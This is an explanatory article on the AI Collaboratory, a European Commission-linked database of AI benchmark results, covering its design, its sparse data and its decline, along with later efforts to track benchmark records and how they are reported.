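# The AI Collaboratory: a project to track AI progress from benchmark results

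## What was the AI Collaboratory, and why was it built?

The AI Collaboratory was an open online database of AI systems, the tests they had taken and their results. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, computer scientists from the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain, built it between about 2018 and 2020 with Emilia Gómez of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They wanted to track AI progress through published test scores and eventually use those scores to work out what AI systems can do in general. Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2021), in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks*, ranked the Collaboratory among the most comprehensive projects of its kind, but wrote that nobody seemed to be maintaining it any more and that they could already get the relevant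 data from Papers with Code, a public website that linked machine-learning papers to code and benchmark results.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks might involve labelling photographs or answering questions about a text. Benchmarks have the same weakness as school spelling tests. If a child studies twenty words overnight and spells them all correctly the next morning, the teacher cannot tell how the child would do on twenty other words of equal difficulty, because the child may have just memorised the list. The teacher cannot observe spelling ability directly and has to estimate it from several tests. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable. An AI capability is also a latent variable. Researchers infer it from a system's results, and it should predict how the system will do on new tasks.

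### The atlas of intelligence

The Collaboratory began as a much larger idea, an "atlas of intelligence". The idea grew out of the *Kinds of intelligence* programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The programme combines computer science with psychology and neurobiology, and its ultimate aim is to map the space of possible intelligences, whether biological, artificial or hybrid. Sixteen researchers from the centre and several other institutions proposed the atlas in a paper for the proceedings of a 2017 conference. The paper appeared in August 2018, with Hernández-Orallo as corresponding author and Martínez-Plumed as a co-author.

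In *Mapping Intelligence* (2018), Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues envisioned an open repository covering humans, other animals, AI systems, hybrids (such as a person with a digital assistant) and collectives such as swarms and societies. They also listed plants, corporations, extinct species and, for speculation, aliens and fictional beings as possible entries.

The project grew out of a complaint that people compared AI with other minds too loosely. In 1994, Steven Pinker wrote that the jobs of gardeners, receptionists and cooks were secure for decades, because perception and action then seemed hardest to automate. By 2016, Andrew Ng thought AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Others compared AI to an earwig or a rat without specifying which of the animal's capacities they meant.

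Existing pictures of the "space of minds" were of limited use because none combined a wide range of minds with real data. Murray Shanahan's chart of human-likeness against consciousness covers a very wide range of beings but isn't based on measurements. Another chart plots real scores on physical and social problems, but only for human children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted to cover a range as wide as Shanahan's using real data. They also disliked the common practice of scaling AI results so that the human score is always 100, which they called a "Ptolemaic" model because it fixes humans at the centre.

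The plan had three parts: an inventory of cognitive systems, a catalogue of behavioural tests and a repository of results. Researchers in AI, animal cognition, psychology, philosophy and design answered a questionnaire about it, mostly favourably. The planners did not treat these answers as validation and paid more attention to the critical comments, looking for omissions and for features that nobody wanted. They advised thinking big but starting small, and did not say which part should come first.

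### The move to the European Commission

In April 2018, the European Commission presented a European strategy on AI. That December, the Commission and the member states followed it with a Coordinated Plan, and the Commission launched AI Watch, a service for monitoring AI's development, uptake and impact in Europe. In *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*, Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues (2020) credit the original idea to staff at DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy. The JRC's Digital Economy Unit, where Martínez-Plumed and Gómez worked, ran the service with DG CONNECT, and a steering group of member-state representatives gave guidance.

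One of AI Watch's jobs was to follow the evolution of AI technology, and the Collaboratory became central to how it did this. In *AI Watch*, a JRC technical report from March 2020, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez kept the three-part plan of inventory, tests and results but narrowed the coverage. The atlas was for "all kinds of intelligence", while the technical report has "all kinds of AI systems, hybrids and collectives thereof", leaving out humans and animals. The most likely reason is the project's move to AI Watch, since a Commission service for monitoring AI had little use for a map of animal intelligence. However, *Tracking AI*, a short paper by the same three researchers for the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), still described the Collaboratory as covering natural intelligence too, and the database's design left room for human and animal test-takers.

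A separate project later pursued the broader idea. *The Atlas of Intelligences*, by Boyle, Cooperrider and colleagues, reported a scoping study for a resource that would help researchers find their way through work on diverse intelligences. The project had funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

Hernández-Orallo's group in Valencia was the JRC's main academic partner, and Desruelle and colleagues thank him as an external expert. The Leverhulme Trust supported the atlas through the Cambridge centre, while EU, Spanish and Valencian research funds and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed. Spanish and Valencian grants also paid for Hernández-Orallo's research stays in Cambridge. After the work moved to the Commission, AI Watch became a funder too. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed,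 Barredo and colleagues, 2021), a separate study of who sets benchmark records, lists AI Watch as the source of Martínez-Plumed's funding.

The ECAI paper also acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, announced what appears to be this grant. It gave 220,000 US dollars to Hernández-Orallo at the University of Cambridge and was one of ten awards from money that Elon Musk had donated. Its stated purpose was to study generality, not to build a database. Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project, which is described in *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The project's questions were how to define generality,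 how it relates to capability and computing resources, and whether a more general system is also more dangerous. The grant and the Collaboratory had people in common and a shared interest in measuring how general AI systems are, but that is hardly enough to make the Collaboratory a Future of Life Institute project.

### From task A to task B

The two-page ECAI paper gives the clearest account of the problem. When an AI system solves a task, researchers struggle to tell whether it would still succeed after a small change in the data, the settings, the research team or the computing power. They want to infer whether a good result on task A carries over to a similar task B. Psychologists use the notion of ability to make this inference, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that AI lacked the tools and data to do the same.

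They had no wish to throw benchmarks away, and credited them with much of the recent progress in machine learning. Their worry was the race for records. A team can often buy a higher score with more data, more computing power or a more specialised system, and the score then reveals less about what the system could do elsewhere. Medicine and engineering are better off in this respect, because they have catalogues that compare treatments or building procedures and record when each works, at what cost and with what risk. The authors gave eight possible reasons why AI had nothing similar:

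- Researchers lack criteria for how specialised or general a system is, and developers are not open about the resources they use.
- Evaluation has become more complex. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, training and test conditions may overlap, and programs that learn by playing against themselves or that generate new content raise further difficulties.
- Nobody has a good account of diversity in AI research, so a dominant approach such as deep learning may be crowding out others unnoticed.
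- The data on AI, and their mapping to abilities, are too thin to show whether progress matches the needs of the labour market.
- There are no comparative studies of whether AI is moving closer to natural intelligence or further from it.
- People confuse repeatability, reproducibility and replicability, which are different standards for confirming a result, and lack ways to certify them.
- Few understand how a technical advance turns into a new service. Engineers grade this on a scale of "technology readiness levels", from basic principle to working product.
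- The field needs a taxonomy of benchmarks that ties each one to capabilities, subfields and techniques.

Complex evaluation, hidden resources and the missing taxonomy directly affect whether a score supports a claim about capability. Research diversity and the path from laboratory to service are questions about the field and its effects, and someone could answer both without learning anything about task B. The authors call most of the questions "intertwined" and use the whole set to justify a shared platform. A database could help most with the taxonomy, and could record resources wherever developers disclosed them. It could do little about overlap between training and testing in experiments others had already run. The worry about benchmarks has lasted. The European Commission (2025) presented a review by JRC researchers of about 110 studies, which again identified key shortcomings in AI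 benchmarking.

Trackers of AI progress already existed, and the ECAI paper lists eight repositories, reports and competitions.

| Initiative | What it offered |
|---|---|
| EFF AI metrics | Problems and progress measures for a subset of AI tasks, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group |
| Papers with Code | The largest open collection of machine-learning papers and their results |
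| NLP-Progress | Progress in natural language processing, annotated by hand |
| RedditSota | Best results on a variety of machine-learning tasks |
| OpenML | A platform for sharing data, algorithms and experiments |
| AI Index | An annual report on AI for policymakers, executives, journalists and researchers |
| Algorithmic Progress | A summary of gains in six domains, including chess and Go |
| Animal-AI Olympics | A competition that set AI agents tasks from research on animal cognition |

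Martínez-Plumed and colleagues objected that such efforts covered only parts of AI, were not fully integrated, had stopped or had no stable institution behind them, or aimed to improve AI research rather than understand it. They did not say which efforts had which faults, and some of the faults did not apply to all of them, since they described Papers with Code as up to date. Two years earlier, Bhatnagar and colleagues had objected more specifically that collections of AI benchmarks rarely grouped their tasks by ability and usually compared specialised systems with an average human.

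The Collaboratory depended on earlier projects, with Papers with Code, the EFF's metrics and OpenML as its main planned sources. Its own contribution would therefore have to come from how it organised and analysed the results, above all from how it inferred capabilities from performance on tasks. For this, the authors looked to psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and especially to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together.

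### What policymakers stood to gain

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote in the technical report that policymakers had "no way of assessing what AI systems can do today and in the future". Governments were making decisions anyway, and several national AI strategies came with catalogues of what research centres and companies claimed they could do. Studies of AI and employment relied on assumptions about what AI could do, as did analyses of its risks. Better evidence about capabilities would have given all of this work a better basis.

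The AI Collaboratory would also have helped officials judge, whenever a new record made the news, whether the system was a small improvement for a few applications or a sign of some more general ability. The European Commission added that policymakers needed accurate forecasts and timelines to act in time. Its *AI Collaboratory* description also set out a plan to link technical results with research activity and with jobs and skills. An official could then have started from an occupation and looked up how AI was doing on the abilities that job requires.

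The plan was for the JRC to update the database each year, for experts to use it to judge trends, breakthroughs and technological readiness, and for a public report to follow. Two annual workshops, one at the JRC and one at a major AI conference, would bring in outside researchers. The authors noted that many such initiatives soon stop because they fail to win enough momentum, funding or popularity, but they wrote in the ECAI paper that *AI Watch*, a European Commission service, "ensures future stability and continuity". AI Watch ran until 2022, and the JRC has since made its Scientific AI Hub the point of reference for its AI research.

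## How did it collect and organise results, and what became of the database?

The AI Collaboratory collected published results from tests run by other researchers. In their March 2020 technical report, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues started from public repositories of benchmark and competition results. They planned to check each repository regularly for new tasks and to track each task's participants, algorithms and changes in scores. They would use this data to calculate yearly figures for performance and for activity in each research area, measuring activity by the number of publications and results. They also wanted to record how much data, computing power and other resources were used, where a source included those figures.

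Papers with Code, the largest source, itself combined results from other collections. These included hand-kept lists such as NLP-Progress and the leaderboards of individual benchmarks, such as SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test from Stanford, and Cityscapes, which tests how well a system labels the parts of a street scene. A score could therefore be copied from a paper to a list, then to Papers with Code and then to the Collaboratory, and an error at any step would carry through to the later ones. The project also listed sources it might add later, including the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of chess programs.

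The data was fairly easy to get. Papers with Code released its evaluation tables as files, updated them weekly and let anyone copy and adapt them. The EFF kept its metrics in a programming notebook on GitHub, and OpenML had interfaces that let programs request results. If a repository offered nothing like this, the project planned to scrape it, using a program to extract the numbers from its web pages.

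Cleaning the data was probably harder, though it gets only a sentence in the paper. When Blagec and colleagues imported results from Papers with Code into their own knowledge graph, the Intelligence Task Ontology (ITO), they found more than 800 different names for performance metrics. Some metrics had over 60 variants. Two experts spent several months organising the data. Unless someone merges such names, a search for the best accuracy on a benchmark will miss any results filed under another name.

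Experts would then judge trends, breakthroughs and technology readiness. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave no rule for converting scores into readiness levels, so this step would have depended heavily on judgement. Such a rule would be hard to write, since a system can do well on the Cityscapes benchmark and still be years away from driving a car in traffic.

### Who, what and how

The Collaboratory kept its data in a relational database, which is a set of linked tables. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explained in the ECAI paper that each result has three main dimensions: who, what and how. The "who" is an agent, which can be a program, a human or an animal. The "what" is a task, which can be anything from one Atari game to a whole dataset. The "how" is the testing method, including details such as the number of training frames. Each result links one agent, one task and one method, and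 records a value and its metric.

Contributors could add as many attributes as they liked, such as the hardware an agent ran on or the year a game came out. Agents and tasks also had "is a" relations, each with a source and a weight between 0 and 1. The weight expressed how far the relation held, so a task could draw partly on one ability and partly on another. One of the project's examples links Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) to common sense, citing a 2014 work by Hector Levesque as the source.

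The sources matter because researchers disagree about how to classify tasks. A psychologist might file a puzzle under a theory of human intelligence and an engineer might file it under language processing, and the database could hold both classifications. The ECAI paper states that "there is no single true hierarchy". Users could group tasks into clusters and eventually into abilities, and group agents into families or technologies. Agents could also be human, and one example row puts a human Atari player under *Homo sapiens*, within the apes. Because the database accepted competing classifications, it could not settle disagreements between them, and a weight of 0.7 was only as reliable as the work cited for it.

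Two of the project's Atari entries show how the tables relate to each other. DQN was a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error, and Gorila was a 2015 system that spread the same kind of learning over many machines.

| Table and field | DQN | Gorila |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: type | Deep reinforcement learning (weight 1) | Deep reinforcement learning (weight 1) |
| Agent: parallel workers | 1 | 100 |
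| Task | Breakout | Alien |
| Method: training frames | 50 million | 200 million |
| Method: procedure | Other | Human starts |
| Method: games in the test | 7 | 49 |
| Result: score | 225 | 813.5 |

To add the DQN entry, a contributor first enters the source, the 2013 paper *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They then enter the agent, task and method. The result goes in last because it needs the identifiers that the database has given to those three.

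If the contributor leaves out the method, readers learn only that DQN scored 225 on Breakout, and can't tell whether that was its best score or its average. The project calls the method "DQN best", which suggests that 225 was the score of the program's best game.

The loss is greater when someone compares two programs. Breakout and Alien award points differently, so the scores of 225 and 813.5 can't be compared. But if a user looked up both programs on the same game and found Gorila ahead, the method table would show that Gorila had trained on four times as many frames and that its test games began from positions human players had reached. Without that table, the user could easily attribute the whole gap to a better algorithm.

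The method table also helps in judging whether success on one task carries over to another. Its fields appear to show that DQN's developers tuned its parameters on seven games and tested it on seven, while Gorila's developers tuned on five and tested on 49. If so, most of Gorila's test games were not used to tune it, which makes its scores better evidence of how it would do on another game.

The division between the tables is imperfect because it splits up information about resources. Gorila's 100 workers are in the agent table, while the training frames are in the method table, although both are resources used to produce the result. Anyone comparing resources fairly would have to consult both tables.

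### Searches and progress plots

Users explored the database through a web page with filters beside a plot. Users who chose image classification, for example, saw how various systems had done on benchmarks such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). The plot mixed different metrics, so a higher point did not always mean a better system. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also described tools for saving filters, comparing groups of systems and analysing trends.

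A second view showed one benchmark's scores over time and drew their Pareto frontier, which is the series of results that beat all earlier ones. If three systems score 80% in 2015, 78% in 2016 and 85% in 2017, the first and third are on the frontier. Some of the same researchers later studied who sets such records.

A history of record scores leaves out systems that score lower but use fewer resources. If the 2016 system had needed a hundredth of the computing power, it might have been the most important of the three, but only a plot of scores against resources would show this. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommended this kind of analysis. They also noted that AI papers usually neglect the resources used, so the data for such a plot would have been missing for many systems.

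### A mostly empty table

On 25 November 2019 the database held 1,800 agents, 581 tasks and 6,720 results, an average of about 3.7 results per agent and 11.6 per task. The results covered at most 0.64% of the 1,045,800 possible pairs of agent and task. The share was lower if some pairs had more than one result, as happens when researchers test the same program by two methods.

Some of the gaps are harmless, such as the lack of a photo-labelling result for a chess program. The number of agents overstates the variety of systems, because different set-ups of one algorithm could count as separate agents. For example, "weka.PART(1)_65", from OpenML, is one version of a rule-learning program called PART.

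Even so, the gaps limited what anyone could do with the data. The most direct way to compare two agents is on a task that both have taken, but the average agent had been tested on fewer than four tasks. Estimating an agent's abilities from so few results is even harder than comparing it with another agent.

Collecting more results does not necessarily make the table more complete. By August 2021, Blagec and colleagues had 26,495 results in ITO, almost four times as many as the Collaboratory had in 2019, but these were spread across 3,633 benchmark datasets, an average of about 7.3 each. New benchmarks appear all the time, and each one adds gaps to the table unless researchers run old systems on it.

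### What became of the database

The technical report announced yearly updates and reports, and gave dates for the first two workshops. One, on evaluating AI progress, was due in June 2020 at the ECAI conference in Santiago de Compostela. The other, on the Collaboratory, was due at the JRC that autumn. The ECAI paper appeared in the conference proceedings. The project advertised the Collaboratory workshop as still to be announced and gave no date.

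In 2021 Blagec and colleagues considered the Collaboratory as a source of data for ITO. They described its hierarchical organisation and its diagrams, which combined all the results for a broad area such as language processing to show progress over time. As outsiders to the project, they cautiously remarked that nobody seemed to be maintaining it.

It is still hard to reconcile with the confidence the ECAI paper expressed in the Commission's backing, since AI Watch was running at the time. Backing from a stable institution evidently wasn't enough, because a database like this also needs people whose job is to keep importing and cleaning new results long after the first publications.

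The Collaboratory's data overlapped with Papers with Code, as Blagec and colleagues also noted. This is a fair criticism of the data but less so of the design, because the project was always meant to take results from elsewhere. Its own additions were the method table, the weighted relations and support for human and animal test-takers, which were of little use to a team that mainly wanted benchmark scores.

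### The closure of Papers with Code

Skipping a database whose contents were already in Papers with Code made sense in 2021, but a second copy became clearly valuable when Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by a company that offers a rival tracker, the leaderboards are gone and the old web address now leads to another company's list of trending papers.

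Papers with Code joined Facebook AI, now part of Meta, in 2019, with a promise to remain neutral, open and free. It later went offline without notice, and visitors landed on its GitHub page instead, according to a blog post from the TIB, a German national library, reproduced on home.social's *#papers-with-code* page. In the Hacker News discussion of nielz_r's *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026), a user named jeffreysmith, who claims to have handled the acquisition for Facebook and managed the team afterwards, wrote that the company abandoned the original mission and "let the original community resource rot". If that is right, the site was in decline well before it closed.

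Accounts differ on how much was lost. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists historical benchmark tables, task leaderboards and links between papers and independent code among the losses, and says the information can't be fully recovered. But Coursera's *Papers with Code* says the data remain publicly available. Both can be partly right, because copies of the data files survive but don't replace a website where researchers can look up results and add new ones.

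The TIB's Open Research Knowledge Graph had imported benchmarks from Papers with Code in 2021, and ITO also preserves results up to August 2021. The Knowledge Graph's staff now cite their import as a reason for public bodies to duplicate data that companies control. That would also have been a reason to keep the Collaboratory going, even if all its scores had been available elsewhere.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took over the role of Papers with Code. Papers with Code had accepted any result reported in a paper, but Hugging Face's leaderboards required the model to be publicly available on its platform, which excludes many systems whose developers publish scores without releasing the model. In February 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Changelog* (2026) that benchmark datasets could host leaderboards and that users could submit results from evaluations they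 had run.

A closer replacement followed in May 2026, when Niels Rogge of Hugging Face launched a new Papers with Code at a different address. He used AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and checked the results himself. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reported that the site had about 3,000 evaluations a week after the launch, fewer than half as many as the Collaboratory had in 2019. The site's search now covers more than 110,000 papers, according to a summary of Rogge's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*.

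Rogge began with well-known papers that he knew reported leading results. This is a sensible way to fill a leaderboard quickly, but it is less suited to working out what AI systems can do in general, because failures and middling scores matter as much as records for that.

### Shared formats for results

More recent projects have addressed the same problem as the Collaboratory's method table. One of them, Every Eval Ever, is a common format for AI evaluation results, together with a community repository of results in that format. The format has fields for the settings used to produce a score, such as the prompt's wording and the maximum answer length, and for whether the model's developer or an outsider ran the test. Converters translate the output of several widely used testing programs into the format, so contributors don't have to fill in everything by hand.

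*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and of the models. The three parts correspond closely to the Collaboratory's how, what and who. But the Collaboratory allowed any number of competing hierarchies of tests, while Evaluation Cards gives each score one path through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric. For instance, the path shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark within the MATH family. A fixed path makes scores easier to trace, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to regroup tasks by the abilities they require.

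Evaluation Cards has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or around 17.5 results per model. At most 2.8% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark have a result, which is still a larger share than in the Collaboratory's database.

The larger gap is in the testing details. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second result to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in just over half of the cases. It is often impossible to say why, because so few settings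 were recorded.

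## Who sets the records on AI benchmarks?

Collaborations between universities and companies were more likely than other groups to set new records on popular AI benchmarks, according to the 2021 study of research communities by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. The researchers took about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks from Papers with Code and linked them to the papers that reported them. They had an average of 80 results per benchmark, far more than the Collaboratory had per task, so they could trace who held each record over time.

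The study was separate from the Collaboratory but closely related to it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo worked on both, and wrote the study with Pablo Barredo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. It came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as part of the Commission's AI Watch work.

The researchers had presented an earlier version, covering "over twenty" benchmarks, at the 2020 ECAI workshop on evaluating AI progress. Three of the four were among the workshop's organisers, along with Emilia Gómez and Giuditta Di Prato of the JRC, according to the ECAI 2020 list of workshops. The summary of the workshop version uses the term "breakthroughs", which the researchers changed to "performance jumps" in the journal version. The later term is better because a record can be a very small improvement.

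### How the study found communities

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked for communities of researchers and institutions that went beyond direct co-authorship, because a list of co-authors leaves out many of the ties between researchers. If Ana writes a paper with Ben, and Ben writes another with Carla, Ana and Carla probably belong to the same circle even though they have never published together.

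Martínez-Plumed and colleagues started from the papers behind the results, which list the authors and their institutions. These names form a network, and a community is a cluster with many links inside it and few to the rest. The researchers cite a 2004 algorithm by Aaron Clauset, Mark Newman and Cristopher Moore for finding such clusters. The algorithm first puts every member in its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger most improves a score called modularity, stopping when no merger improves it.

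Modularity compares the share of links that fall inside clusters with the share expected by chance. Each cluster contributes the share of all links that fall inside it, minus the square of the share of link-ends that belong to its members. The modularity is the sum of these contributions. For example, if a network has two clusters, each with half of the link-ends, random linking would put 50% of the links inside clusters. If 90% of the links actually fall inside them, the modularity is 0.9 minus 0.5, or 0.4.

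The resulting communities are statistical groupings, and their members may not think of themselves as a team. A community can also look like a partnership between a university and a company only because one researcher moved from the university to the company.

### Records, jumps and efficiency

The state-of-the-art front is the line of successive records, as in the Collaboratory's progress plots, and each new record is called a jump. A community's activity is the number of results it reports, and its efficiency is a measure of its jumps relative to its activity.

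In an invented example, a benchmark starts with a best score of 70%, and two communities then report ten results. Community X includes a university and a company, while community Y includes only universities.

| Order | Community | Score | Jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | 68% | No |
| 2 | X | 74% | Yes |
| 3 | Y | 73% | No |
| 4 | Y | 71% | No |
| 5 | X | 72% | No |
| 6 | Y | 76% | Yes |
| 7 | Y | 75% | No |
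| 8 | X | 81% | Yes |
| 9 | X | 80% | No |
| 10 | Y | 79% | No |

Y is more active, with six results to X's four, but X set two of the three records. Half of X's results set a record, compared with a sixth of Y's, so X is three times as efficient on this measure.

Ten results are far too few to support a conclusion about the two communities. If the three records had fallen on the ten results at random, X would have had at least two of them a third of the time. Larger samples help, but testing many hypotheses creates another problem. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty tests of effects that don't exist will produce one false finding on average. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite Carlo Bonferroni, after whom the standard correction is named. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty tests, each result would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%.

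### Which communities set the records?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that communities were more likely to improve the best score if they were hybrid, included several institutions, or persevered. Setting a record was also a "watershed" for many members, which suggests that it affected what they did next.

The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a news article about the study, adds that a community was more likely to beat existing results if it included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) summarises the study as showing that long-term hybrid communities dominated the records, and that most of these communities combined American or Asian universities with technology giants. This summary does not mention European universities,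 but a company's nationality is a poor guide to where its researchers work. Google, for example, has AI laboratories in London and Zurich.

These findings overlap a good deal, so they are not separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. Nearly every hybrid community also counts as a multi-institution one, because a university and a company are already two institutions. Communities with a technology giant are also hybrid if they include a university.

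Persistence is the hardest finding to interpret. A group that reports more results has more chances to set a record. If each result had a 10% chance, a group with ten results would set at least one record 65% of the time. Dividing jumps by activity corrects for this, but not for groups that carry on because they have succeeded. If a record really is a watershed for the people who set it, records may cause some of the persistence.

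Records also get harder to set as results accumulate, even when nobody is improving. If scores were random, the tenth result would have a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth only one in a hundred. A community that entered a benchmark early could therefore look more efficient than an equally good one that entered late.

### Why would companies have an advantage?

A hybrid community might do well because university and company researchers complement each other, or because the company has more computing power, more data or better-paid staff. The association between company membership and records fits all of these explanations.

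There is independent evidence that computing power matters. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that as the gap in computing resources between industry and universities widened, academic-only teams became rarer in research that needs a lot of computing, especially research on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. This is also only a correlation, but it makes explanations based on teamwork alone less convincing.

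Companies also seem to produce more influential work per paper. *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nearly all major corporate laboratories published far fewer machine-learning papers than universities, yet their papers drew significantly more citations. This resembles the pattern of X and Y in the example, with less activity and more success. But a famous company's name may attract citations by itself, and companies can hire researchers whose papers would have done well anywhere.

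A better test would follow the same researchers before and after they joined a company, or compare teams that had used equal amounts of computing power. Published results rarely include the data on computing power needed for the second comparison.

Published results also leave out failed attempts. If a company trains fifty versions of a model and reports only the best, while a university trains two and reports both, the company looks more efficient because only one result is counted for it, although it did twenty-five times as much training.

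Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that their results can't be extrapolated beyond the popular machine-learning benchmarks they selected, although others could apply the method to robotics or other areas of AI. They put accompanying material on GitHub.

### What a record leaves out

By 2021, benchmark results had become a major indicator of the quality of new research papers. The European Commission described benchmarking as gradually replacing peer review and other traditional ways of judging research. This is probably an overstatement, since journals and conferences still use peer review. The more influential a benchmark becomes, the more careers and funding depend on doing well on it. Very quick progress can then be a warning sign that researchers are fitting their systems to the test, which does less to solve the problem the test is meant to represent. Once researchers solve a benchmark,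 they replace it with a harder one and the process starts again.

According to the Commission, the study's main conclusion was that people should judge a breakthrough on several dimensions, not only on whether it beats a previous score. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had already argued for this with other researchers in a 2018 preprint, *Accounting for the neglected dimensions of AI progress*. The neglected dimensions are the resources needed to build and run a system, including data, computing power and human effort. Different people may pay for these resources. A developer pays to train a model, for instance, while its users may pay each time they run it.

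The preprint proposed counting a system as an advance if it extends the Pareto surface, the set of systems that nobody can improve on in one respect without giving something up in another. Suppose one system labels 90% of photographs correctly after training on a million hand-labelled examples, and a second labels 89% correctly after training on a thousand. The second sets no record, but it would be far more useful to a hospital that can label only a thousand scans.

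The 2021 study measures efficiency by comparing records with published results. It doesn't count these costs, so a community could be very efficient in this sense while spending more money on each record than any other.

The size of a jump can be just as misleading. The forum post *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values inside a neural network during training. It was a relatively large advance, and removing it would greatly harm later systems, but the paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. According to the post, the researchers probably stopped tuning once they had beaten the record. If so, a plot of records makes progress look smoother than it is, because teams have little reason to find out how far a new idea can go.

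The opposite error is to treat a tiny gain as evidence that one system is better overall. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) argues that a state-of-the-art claim usually implies a meaningful lead on most tasks, which a slightly higher average cannot establish. A model could rank first on average by doing much better on one task and slightly worse on all the others. Across ten leaderboards, more than half the comparisons between top models lacked support for at least one property that such a claim implies.

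### Most benchmarks are not popular

The 25 benchmarks in the 2021 study had attracted an unusually large number of results. Ott and colleagues, whose team included builders of the ITO knowledge graph, first collected data on 1,688 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, and the published version of their study covers 3,765. A large share of these benchmarks soon approached saturation, the point at which scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish the best systems. Many others were never widely used.

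The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks*, a news article on the earlier version, reported that 66% of benchmarks had more than three results over time. The remaining third had three or fewer, which is hardly enough to analyse as a sequence of records. A community could hold the record on one of these benchmarks simply because nobody else had tried it.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite two well-known benchmarks that followed different paths. Scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, kept improving, while UCF101, a test of recognising human actions in video, became saturated. Ott and colleagues also found that gains could come in unforeseen bursts after stagnation, so a plateau does not show that a problem has reached its limit. They called for large-scale collaboration and for research that connects benchmark gains with AI's real-world usefulness.

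Saturation remains common among tests of language models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 of them and found that nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Benchmarks compiled by experts resisted saturation better, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference. The result for private data is surprising, because secrecy should stop developers from training on the answers. One possible reason is that models can improve enough to saturate a test they have never seen.

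### Companies now choose which results to show

The 2021 study treated a benchmark as a contest in which research groups reported results on the same test and anyone could see who was ahead. AI companies now announce many of their results in blog posts and press releases, and choose which tests to mention.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collects the benchmarks mentioned in announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of these releases, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones. Only a few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics).

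About 146 of the benchmarks (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The announcements therefore can't show which developer is ahead on most of the benchmarks. For each benchmark that only one developer reported, the 2021 method would give that developer the record. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve more as flexible "narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Developers described the same benchmark as a test of different skills, depending on the story they were telling.

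The case for selective publicity is strong, but the study does not prove that comparable results are unavailable elsewhere, because it left out technical reports and model cards, where developers describe a model in more detail. A developer may have run a test without advertising the score. The study also covers only one year of releases, so it can't show whether developers shared more benchmarks in the past.

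Companies also write many of the tests. Of the author affiliations on the highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% were with industry and 39.0% with universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3% and the university share 33.0%. The gap was greatest among benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, where industry accounted for 64.5% of the 2025 affiliations. Among those that Chinese developers highlighted, the shares were almost equal, at 46.2% for industry and 45.4% for universities.

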